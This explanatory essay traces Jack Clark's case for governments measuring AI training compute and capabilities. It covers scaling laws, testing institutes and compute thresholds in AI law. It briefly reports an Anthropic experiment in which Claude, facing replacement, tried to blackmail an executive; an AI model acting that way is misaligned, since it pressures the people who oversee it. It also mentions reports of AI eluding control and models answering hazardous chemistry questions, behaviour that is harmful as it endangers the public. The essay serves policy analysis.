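# Jack Clark's case for measuring compute and AI capabilities as tools of policy

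## Who Jack Clark is and what there is to measure

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Since at least 2018 he has argued that governments need to measure AI themselves to make good policy about it. By measuring AI, he means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about it, and by monitoring, he means repeating the measurement to show changes over time. Governments can measure both the inputs that go into building an AI system and its outputs, which are what the finished system can do. The most important input here is computing power.

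Clark began as a technology journalist. He covered distributed computer systems for The Register and neural networks for Bloomberg, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre where he was later a fellow. At Bloomberg he printed out research papers and charted how well AI systems recognised images and played Atari games. He recalled in *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, a podcast interview of June 2026, that he became convinced from these charts that AI was a general-purpose technology at its very beginning. He left journalism in 2016 and became OpenAI's strategy and communications director, then its policy director, and later co-founded Anthropic. He also helped to found and co-chaired the AI Index, Stanford University's annual collection of data about AI. He and the computer scientist Ray Perrault signed Stanford HAI's *Artificial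 Intelligence Index Report 2024* as co-directors, and Perrault and Yolanda Gil have since become the co-chairs. In March 2026 Anthropic made Clark its Head of Public Benefit and put him in charge of the new Anthropic Institute, which publishes what the company learns about AI while building it.

The best-known early version of Clark's argument appears in a product announcement, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The post, published that February, introduced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. OpenAI held back the full model, fearing that people would use it to generate deceptive or abusive text at scale, and released a much smaller one. Clark and his six co-authors wrote that governments should consider starting or expanding programmes to track more methodically how AI spreads and affects society, and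 to "measure the progression in the capabilities of such systems". They argued that this would give AI labs and governments better evidence for deciding what to publish and what policies to adopt.

OpenAI's own situation illustrated this fairly well. When it released a somewhat larger version that May, it said it had considered how easily people could use each size of model, how soon others might replicate the work, and how people had used the models in practice. Most of these are facts about the world outside the company. OpenAI had to infer several of them and admitted it was still uncertain about some.

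Clark had made the case under his own name ten months before GPT-2. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) gave a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives three recommendations, the third of which was measurement. His work on the AI Index had shown him how much basic information was missing. Self-driving car companies kept their performance figures secret, robotics had no standard test environments, and there was little data on where governments and firms were using AI. He suggested that one agency, perhaps the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), take the lead on measurement. He also told the lawmakers that studying a subject directly was the surest way to a correct view of it, however well-meaning witnesses like him might be. That advice still holds up, since he has since worked at companies whose products a government would be measuring. He set out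 the proposal at length in a 2021 paper, and stood by the GPT-2 passage in a 2024 retrospective that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) excerpted.

### Inputs: counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP here is a total count of operations, not a rate per second. Training compute excludes inference compute, which is the computation a model uses after training each time it answers or acts.

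For language models there is a simple estimate. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out the cost per token as follows. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then requires a backward pass, a calculation of how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, and this costs about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. The total is 6 FLOP for each parameter and each token:

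C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and a training set of 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The formula is approximate because Kaplan and colleagues left out some smaller terms, including one that grows with the length of text the model handles at once. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that doubling either N or D doubles C. A large model with brief training can therefore have the same compute as a small model with long training, and C alone doesn't show which one a developer trained.

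When a developer has not published N and D, an outsider can estimate compute from the hardware instead. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, used both methods. For AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the present era of AI, they multiplied the number of graphics chips (two) by the running time (five and a half days), the chips' top speed, and an assumed utilisation of one third. This gave about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, while counting the operations directly gave 4.7 × 10^17. The two methods don't always agree so closely, but Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a quantity that grows this fast.

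They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system. It had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. Clark took the figure to Congress the following summer. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2019) compared it with Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for improvement in computer chips, under which the increase over the same period would have been 12-fold. He warned that people are bad at grasping what a 300,000-fold change implies.

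The tenfold rate has not lasted. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, shows training compute for frontier language models growing by a factor of five each year since 2020, which means doubling every 5.2 months. The group's longer series, which begins in 2010, shows growth by a factor of 4.4 each year, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to higher spending and less to better hardware. In mid-2026 the largest known training run was that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, around a billion times the training compute of AlexNet.

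### Outputs: benchmarks and capability evaluations

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare one model with another and this year's models with last year's. In his 2019 testimony, Clark relied on a famous one, the ImageNet competition, in which a program had to name the object in a photograph. Given five guesses, the best program was right about 72 percent of the time in 2010 and more than 97 percent in 2017. But he told the committee that progress on one dataset correlates only loosely with performance on other tasks, and that a system's accuracy can fall on people or products unlike those in its training data.

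Benchmarks also become less useful once the best models score close to the maximum, because the test can no longer distinguish between them or measure further progress. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, recently rose from 60 to nearly 100 percent, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*. Keeping a continuous record therefore requires building harder and harder tests and finding some way to relate their scores to the old ones.

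A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a particular thing that matters for policy, such as help with a cyberattack. In an example described in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026), Anthropic's testers had Claude scan the Firefox web browser's code for security flaws, then tested whether it could develop ways to exploit them without human help. A fixed set of hacking problems can serve as both a benchmark and a capability evaluation. The difference is that benchmark scores are used to rank models, while a capability evaluation is supposed to show officials whether there is something to worry about.

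Policymakers care about a model's outputs because the outputs, rather than the amount of computation, can harm people. But testing outputs requires a model that is at least partly trained and a tester who has thought of the right test, whereas a developer can calculate training compute before the run begins.

### Why compute looked useful for forecasting

In *AI and Compute*, Amodei and Hernandez named three drivers of progress: better algorithms, more data and more compute. They wrote that the first two were hard to track, whereas compute was "unusually quantifiable". But being easy to count would not make compute worth measuring unless it also had a steady relation to results. Kaplan and colleagues published evidence of such a relation two years later, in their work on scaling laws.

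A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's average prediction error, or loss, from its compute, data or size. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is high when the token that did come next had a low probability, and researchers average it over a large sample of text. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that when the developer divides the compute well between model size and data, loss falls as a power of compute:

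L ∝ C^-0.05

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or about 0.89, an 11 percent cut. Because the exponent is small, halving the loss takes about a million times (2^20) the compute, which would be between eight and nine years of growth at the rate Epoch AI currently estimates. People were impressed by how regular the relation was across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

The scaling law is still a fit to data, not a law of nature. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the line but noted that it must eventually flatten, since loss cannot fall to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 treatise on the theory of deep learning, therefore adds a constant to the formula, L = L∞ + A × C^-α, where L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute removes and A and α come from the fit. It treats the formula as a local empirical model because different experimental set-ups produce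 different slopes.

A company deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on a training run could use this regularity to estimate the return first. It was also useful to outsiders such as governments. If compute was growing at a known rate and loss fell predictably with compute, they could expect the next models to be better than the present ones and estimate when they would arrive.

The 2018 analysis itself suggested that an official who watched only the largest training runs would miss important results. Amodei and Hernandez listed some that had needed very little compute. One was *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design underlying GPT-2 and the models in the scaling-law study. They estimated its training compute at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, nearly 900 times less than their figure for another machine-translation system.

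### Predictable averages, abrupt abilities

A lower loss does not show what a model can do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) is an Anthropic paper on which Clark was the last author and Hernandez one of three core research contributors. It argued that large models combine a highly predictable average loss with particular abilities that nobody can predict. It compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is much easier to forecast than a given day. Any one task is a tiny slice of everything a language model does, so performance on it can change sharply while the average moves smoothly.

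Their clearest example is three-digit addition in GPT-3. OpenAI trained this successor to GPT-2 in a range of sizes, and the versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8 percent right, and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Someone who plotted only the smaller models' results would have concluded that language models cannot add.

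Some of that jump may come from the scoring, which counts a sum as correct only if every digit is. If a model gets each of three digits right 20 percent of the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right 0.8 percent of the time. At 43 percent per digit the figure is 8 percent, and at 93 percent it is 80 percent. So fairly steady improvement per digit can look like a leap on the chart. The last two models also differ 13-fold in size, with no model between them to show the shape of the curve. This matters more to a researcher hoping to find early signs of an ability than to an official who needs to know whether the model can do the whole task. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that in their experience, which they called anecdotal, abrupt jumps occurred in a minority of tasks but were not especially rare.

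A second problem is that an ability can go unnoticed until someone thinks to ask for it. To show this, Ganguli and colleagues chose a task that they believe no language model should perform, predicting which criminal defendants will reoffend. They used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and compared the models with COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. Accuracy rose with model size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63 percent, while COMPAS reached 66 percent. The model was also biased, and when the prompt mentioned race, its false-alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Nobody would have known to look for this from the compute figure or the loss.

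The case for measurement therefore covers both compute and capabilities. Measuring compute can show that a more capable model is coming, but only testing can show what that model does. Ganguli and colleagues asked governments to support measuring and monitoring both the harmful and beneficial capabilities of AI systems already in use. They also wanted tools that search for new abilities, because a fixed test finds only what its designers thought to look for.

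At least one large change has since not shown up in the growth of training compute, which increases fivefold each year. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so use more compute at inference. Since that release, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

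## Asking governments to build their own capacity to measure AI

The GPT-2 announcement included only one sentence on the idea. Clark developed it two and a half years later with Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments struggle to govern AI partly because they know too little about it and learn it too late. Companies had put face recognition, tools for faking video and biased language software into use before officials knew how to handle them. Officials then slowly gathered experts to advise on one problem at a time. They manage the economy differently because they have regular figures for inflation.

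Whittlestone and Clark thought governments could close much of the gap, because researchers already published benchmark scores, papers and code that an agency could collect. They also thought officials could anticipate problems, because the technologies then causing them had been in development for well over a decade. This describes face recognition well but is less true of language models, whose abilities can go unnoticed until after release.

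### What to measure, and who should do it

Whittlestone and Clark's definition of measurement includes even rough figures. A government that monitors several things at once can compare their trends. If it found that software for attacking computer systems was improving faster than software for defending them, for example, it could put more money into defence.

They proposed measuring both AI systems already in use and new capabilities that had yet to spread. A government could test systems in use for bias, for reliability in unfamiliar conditions and for abilities with both civilian and military uses. For new capabilities, it could count papers to see which fields were attracting researchers, follow benchmark scores to see which were progressing, and track the data, computing power and money going in. It could also combine existing tests. Researchers have made harder variants of ImageNet,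 including one set of photographs that AI systems are unusually likely to misclassify and another of cartoons and sculptures. If scores on ImageNet rise while scores on the variants lag, image recognition is improving in capability faster than in reliability.

They listed six uses for the results. An agency could check whether products comply with regulation, and keep checking as developers update them. It could rank systems by fairness or energy use, much as the Energy Star label does for appliances. The rankings would guide buyers and give companies a reason to improve. The agency could also define what an AI impact assessment has to cover, compare its country's AI research with that of other countries, and see where research money would do the most good. Finally, it could get early warning of large changes.

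Whittlestone and Clark worried that a government might create a measurement office whose findings never reached decision-makers, so they suggested starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a clear policy need. One would examine whom AI datasets leave out, another would keep a national record of harm caused by AI, and another would track who controls the talent, computing power and data. They also favored competitions, such as the one Amazon ran for warehouse robots from 2015 to 2017. They understood that Amazon ended it because progress was slower than the company had hoped. A government might have continued it, because it is useful to know that robots are improving slowly.

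Outside researchers could do some of this work, but Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to set the goals and hold the core data and tools. A government's own staff would produce measurements that fit the decisions officials face. The work would also train civil servants to understand AI and advise other departments. The government could then reuse its tools for new questions without depending on a contractor.

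### From Gender Shades to NIST

Their main example began outside government. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The programs' performance varied with the person's gender and skin type, and IBM responded by updating its system. In 2019 NIST published demographic results from its Face Recognition Vendor Test. It had tested more than 100 systems from a range of companies and found significant differences between demographic groups. It also published 1,200 pages of technical analysis, which covered the problems of individual systems.

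NIST could cover far more products than two academics could, and in more detail. The academics' own study, Gender Shades, drew on a dataset and a method that NIST had developed earlier. Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether software could classify a person's gender, while NIST tested whether it could recognise the person. Both projects tested products at a single point in time, whereas Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test products on the market continuously, so that a regulator could see which ones fell below a known standard.

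### Early warning from compute

Whittlestone and Clark proposed tracking computing power to get early warning. They wrote that for language models there was "a direct relationship" between the compute used in development and the potential for benefit or harm. A government that knew where companies were using large amounts of compute would know early who was likely to release a highly capable system. They cited the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues for this relationship, but those laws link compute to prediction error, and the step to effects on society was their own. Tracking compute can still be useful, because listing companies to watch takes much less precision than forecasting what their models will do.

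In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark said they expected a government to study what was commercially available, and that they were not asking for more access than a standard customer would have. Customers cannot see how much compute went into a model, so a government with only that access would have to rely on what companies chose to publish and on outsiders' estimates. It would often learn of a large training run only after the run had finished. Whittlestone and Clark did leave room for companies to share confidential information about emerging security threats.

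### Taking the request to Washington

Over the next four years Clark and Anthropic put the request to Congress and the White House, and the reasons they gave changed. Much of the 2021 paper had been about bias and fairness. Clark (2022), in *How testing and experimental infrastructure will let the United States take advantage*, told a Senate committee that the country needed to measure and monitor AI at home and abroad to know whether it was ahead of or behind its competitors. He pointed out that Huawei had published a replication of GPT-3 less than a year after OpenAI described the original. He also asked for testbeds, which are shared facilities for running the same tests on many developers' systems, and suggested that NIST send out teams to find where tests were most lacking.

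In April 2023, Anthropic put a figure on this request in a memo, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST*. It asked Congress for 22 more AI posts at NIST and $15 million more than in fiscal year 2023. NIST had already requested about 11 of those posts and $5 million of the money. The new posts would have doubled the agency's AI staff, so only about 22 people can have been doing this work at the time. With the money, NIST could build a voluntary testbed for language models, similar to the face recognition test, where developers could find problems before release and compare their models with the best available. Because the testbed would be voluntary, it would reveal little about developers who chose not to use it.

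In February 2024 Clark testified to the House, mainly in support of the National AI Research Resource, a public computing facility for academics. He mentioned NIST's funding only in passing. He also told the committee that training a frontier model had cost between $1 million and $5 million in 2020 and between $50 million and $100 million in 2022 and 2023. An outsider could only have estimated these figures, but Anthropic had trained models in each range.

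By 2025 the main reason for building this capacity was national security. In a March submission on the White House's planned AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) asked the new Trump administration to keep the US AI Safety Institute, the testing body set up by the previous administration. It wanted NIST to develop national security tests with AI developers, and wanted the government to have classified computers to run them on and a team with expertise in both AI and security. The company reported that its newest model was getting better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. Anthropic also proposed that the White House track how investment in computing power relates to economic performance.

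In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) asked a House committee that June to fund federal testing for both security risks and behaviour like that seen in one Anthropic experiment. In the experiment, Claude acted as an assistant at a fictional company and learned from emails that an executive was about to replace it. In some runs it tried to blackmail him. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers that September, Clark (2025) urged Congress to authorise the federal testing centre permanently.

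### What governments built

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, in late 2023. In August 2024 Anthropic signed a voluntary agreement that let the institute test its models before and after release. This went well beyond the 2021 footnote, since ordinary customers cannot test unreleased models. Clark said the agreement gives Anthropic access to the government's expertise on threats and gives officials an early view of new models, while Anthropic alone decides whether and when to release them.

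The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It kept the voluntary agreements and gave the centre a national security mission that included testing Chinese models. When the AI Action Plan confirmed this role in July, Anthropic welcomed it and called for more investment in CAISI. The company also wanted the plan to do more to require developers to report their safety tests publicly.

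The centre has since struggled. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST became acting director. By November the centre still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had lost staff and stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. It had also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, at most a fifth of what Clark said it cost to train one frontier model in 2022 or 2023. A House committee did advance a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security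 center measure advanced by House Science*).

Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the science and technology department, has about eight times the annual budget of America's CAISI by ABC News' comparison, or roughly $80 million. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than CAISI would receive in 16 years at its present level. The institute tests the most powerful models before release and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

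Some of the AI Security Institute's work is the kind of monitoring that Whittlestone and Clark meant. The institute has repeatedly measured how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and the institute's latest figure is 4 to 7 months. A government can use such a figure to estimate how long it has to prepare for a new hacking ability.

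In their 2021 paper, Whittlestone and Clark feared that a measurement office would be too distant from decision-makers, and wanted the two to be closely connected. They did not foresee the difficulty the American centre now faces, which is that such an office may be too close. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Publishing the findings would be one safeguard, because outsiders could compare them with the administration's response, but the centre is no longer publishing.

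### Three predictions, five years on

Whittlestone and Clark ended by predicting three consequences if governments did not adopt their proposal. First, companies would exploit the lack of measurement to deploy AI that harmed third parties, and governments would lack the tools to respond. Second, officials' knowledge would fall further behind companies', new products would surprise them, and they would legislate in a hurry. Third, private interests would create their own measurement schemes to serve commercial ends. Nobody can score these predictions strictly, because they had no dates or numbers attached and governments did adopt part of the proposal.

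The second has proved about half true in the United States, where officials were surprised but the White House did not respond with a hasty law. In 2026 there were alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control. The president responded in September with a voluntary safety pact under which he asked companies for "tremendous self-policing". His administration has not said how it will monitor them, according to ABC News.

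There is better evidence for the third. In June 2025 Clark testified to the House committee about the capabilities of the R1 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some public tests had suggested that the updated R1 was close to the best American models, but Anthropic's private tests put it about six months behind. It also refused only 4 of 24 worrying questions about biological weapons, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13. These results may well be right, but they came from a competitor of DeepSeek's, in testimony that also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China. A committee in that position needs a government test to compare with the company's, and Clark was asking Congress to pay for one.

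### Who writes the tests

A government can own a testing centre and still depend on companies for the tests. Whittlestone and Clark saw this risk in Europe's plans to require assessments of high-risk AI systems, and warned that without active government involvement, industry would capture the standards and "mark their own work". Clark's later requests put less emphasis on this risk. In written answers from September 2025, he said the government should assess security risks with the same evaluation frameworks that companies use on their own models. That would make the results easy to compare, but the government would also be likely to miss any danger the companies had failed to think of.

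Clark argues that AI developers and the government each know things the other doesn't. He told the committee that Anthropic's national security expertise is limited compared with the government's, so he wanted federal agencies to develop tests that people would accept as legitimate. He also wanted the tests kept confidential so that developers could not game them. Secrecy protects a test, because a model that has seen the questions in training will score too well, but it also stops outside researchers from checking whether the test is any good.

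CAISSI's work with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for public and private clients, is an early example of such a partnership. In October 2026 Scale released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. DualChem measures how much a model helps a novice and whether the model's safeguards work. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. Models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could have harmful uses.

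According to Scale, the government chose chemistry as the subject and should analyse the results and make policy. Whittlestone and Clark recommended roughly this division of labour. But Scale also told FedScoop that it could "go build this over and over again" in any field the government cared about. If CAISI accepted, it would get its tests quickly, but its staff would get less practice designing them. In their 2021 paper, Whittlestone and Clark had counted on that practice to build expertise inside government.

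### Is it too small a request?

Clark told Congress in June 2025 that developers might be able to build "powerful AI", which he likened to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by late 2026 or early 2027. More money for testing looks modest beside that forecast. Testing does not make a model safe, and Anthropic's agreement with the US government lets the company release a model whatever the testers find. Even the British institute, with its larger budget, thinks current safety methods have "significant limitations" and sees no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

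Others in AI policy have proposed much stronger measures, such as requiring a licence to develop AI systems or temporarily halting development worldwide. In his 2024 retrospective on GPT-2, Clark explained why he increasingly disagreed with them. He argued that "policy is a ratchet" because governments rarely give back a power once they have it. As a warning, he cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he believes discouraged the building of reactors. He also thought that advocates of drastic measures underestimated how unpopular their ideas were and how strong a backlash they could provoke.

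Clark preferred to push for a few measures that would be good in every plausible future, rather than design policy around one confident prediction of disaster. This is sensible when nobody knows which forecast is right, because a pause or a licensing system would have serious drawbacks if the danger turned out to be small. Of those measures, he remained sure only of measurement. People disagree about AI policy largely because they disagree about how fast particular abilities will improve. If more people track those abilities, including people linked to governments, the debate can at least start from shared facts.

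In 2026, however, CAISI, the American testing centre, lost two directors and stopped publishing within a few months. This is awkward for the argument because it shows that government capacity can shrink as well as grow. Clark could fairly reply that the powers he expects to be permanent are those to license or forbid, which the centre doesn't have. But that would make measurement capacity, the policy he regards as safe in every future, easier for a government to neglect than those powers.

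The other weakness is timing, because gathering evidence first works only if there is time to act on it before the harm occurs. Clark's own forecast left less than two years. By March 2025, Anthropic had partly accepted this. In its submission, the company said that developers should have to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks, and that the government first needed the capacity to produce and weigh that evidence. It did not say how much evidence would be enough.

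## Training compute as a legal threshold

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to track computing power to learn which companies to watch. Within three years, the United States and the European Union had written specific amounts of computing power into their rules. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The usual figures are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and people disagree about whether either one identifies the dangerous models.

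### What each threshold triggers

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required US companies to tell the government when they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to share the results of tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) reported that, as of April 2024, no known public model exceeded the general threshold and one appeared to exceed the biological one. The thresholds therefore applied mostly to future models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

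The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. The developer can argue that its model does not belong in this category, and the European Commission can add models trained with less compute.

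California's SB 53 (2025) and New York's RAISE Act both set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations. In California, every developer above the threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only "large" developers must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Lawmakers first set the revenue cutoff for large developers at $100 million, to spare startups, then raised it to $500 million in response to opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). New York also uses revenue only to define large developers, and it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

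### What it costs to reach a threshold

Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, worked out in March 2024 how much a company would have to spend on computing before it reached each line. He took Nvidia's H100, then the newest chip for training AI, which can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. He assumed that a well-run project gets 40 percent of that, or 8 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, and that a large customer pays $2 an hour for each chip:

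8 × 10^14 × 3,600 seconds = 2.88 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour

10^26 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours

34.7 million × $2 ≈ $69 million

Clark multiplied the result by 1.5 to allow for bugs and hardware failures, which gave $104 million for 10^26 FLOP and $10.4 million for 10^25. With the older A100 chip, 10^26 FLOP would cost $119 million before the multiplier. These figures exclude salaries and the experiments that precede the final run.

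The result depends heavily on the assumptions. An H100 is about half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, so reaching the threshold in the 16-bit format would cost around $139 million before Clark's multiplier. Newer chips can lower the cost. Nvidia's B200 can perform about 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At 40 percent efficiency, it would need 15.4 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 FLOP. At a rental price of $4 an hour, that would cost $62 million, or $93 million with the multiplier. Reaching the threshold costs less than in Clark's calculation if a B200 rents for less than $4.50 an hour.

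Clark endorsed neither threshold. He said governments would need to hire people who could interpret the test results. He also said that probably very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run but that many had spent more than $10 million, and he guessed that France's Mistral was among them. He therefore expected the EU to regulate far more companies and AI systems than it had planned for.

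Clark was right about the number of systems. When negotiators agreed on the law in December 2023, the Commission named two models above the threshold, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published the following July, Hooker (2024) still expected the law to affect only a handful. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. Some of them may not be on sale in Europe, and many of the compute figures are estimates by outsiders, but the total is still far above two. The evidence on companies is weaker, because those models came from about a dozen developers, which is not many for a regulator to oversee.

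The number of models above a fixed compute threshold will keep growing. Grok 4's training run used about 50 times as much compute as the EU threshold. At Epoch AI's rate of fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs become ten times larger in about 17 months. A threshold that now covers only the world's largest model will by then cover any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest.

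### The case for compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the best-known defence of compute thresholds and later revised it with Leonie Koessler. On this view, a threshold only selects which models to test, and the tests then determine what rules each model needs. Heim argued that compute suits this purpose because a developer can calculate it before training starts. The developer can then protect the model from theft during training, whereas a test of capabilities comes too late for that.

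Compute is also hard to fake. A developer can lower a benchmark score without changing much about the model, but cutting the training compute will usually make the model worse. Cloud companies can check how much compute a customer has used without seeing the model or its data. Because compute costs money, a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms. Heim accepted that the link between compute and risk was the most disputed part of the argument.

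Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, disputed that link. She argued that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and that some known harms, such as models leaking private information from their training data, already occur far below both. She also doubted that anyone could say which abilities appear at which scale, a problem that Clark and his colleagues at Anthropic had described in 2022. On existing harms, Heim answers that thresholds are meant for risks to society as a whole, and that governments should deal with most other harms through rules on how people use AI. The main disagreement is over whether a model below the threshold can be as dangerous as the models above it.

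### Four ways a model could slip under the line

Better algorithms let a developer get the same abilities from less compute. One of Hooker's examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The saving in compute, which the legal thresholds are based on, was smaller because Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, Llama 3 8B used about a fifth of Falcon 180B's compute.

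Epoch AI has estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate has held, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP at the time of Biden's order would have needed only 10^25 by early 2026. Heim replies that a government can lower the threshold if it needs to. It may not need to, because the companies with the most compute can use the better algorithms too, and their models will probably stay ahead. This is a good argument about which model is the most capable, but it is less reassuring about a fixed danger, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, because training a model with that ability takes less compute every year, whoever is in the lead.

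Inference compute, which a model uses when it answers, does not count towards any of these thresholds. Hooker warned in July 2024 that it could change a model's risks dramatically, and on Epoch AI's index the best models have since improved more than twice as fast as those without reasoning. Some of the compute behind reasoning does count, because developers teach models to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving practice problems during training. Defenders can also say that testers can let a model above the threshold reason for as long as they like, but nobody has to test a model below it.

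Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which usually takes much less compute than building the same abilities from scratch. The preamble to the EU AI Act counts the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, but a company that copies a rival's model uses compute only for the copying, not for the rival's original training run. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. Clark raised a related problem in his newsletter, Import AI, in the spring of 2024. Under the headline "breaking AI policy with evolution", he covered a method from the Japanese startup Sakana AI for breeding new models by merging existing ones, which takes very little new training.

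Training spread over many sites is a smaller problem for now. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. Splitting up a training run does not reduce its legal total, since operations count toward it wherever they happen. But it would weaken Heim's system of checks by cloud companies, because each provider would see only part of the run.

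### Who can move the line

If the relation between compute and risk keeps changing, somebody has to be able to change the threshold. In Europe the Commission can do this itself, and the law requires it to consider better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Heim thinks hardware efficiency should not be a factor, because a more efficient chip makes 10^25 FLOP cheaper but does not make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP more capable. California's legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covers, and instead asked a state agency for yearly recommendations. A 2025 bill in Congress was stricter, and would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition but required a joint resolution of Congress to approve it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

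Hooker would prefer to set the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year, and to combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. Using a percentile would limit the number of covered models. However, developers could not be sure before training whether their models would be covered, which loses one of the main advantages of using compute. A percentile would also cover the same share of models each year, whether nearly all of them were dangerous or none were.

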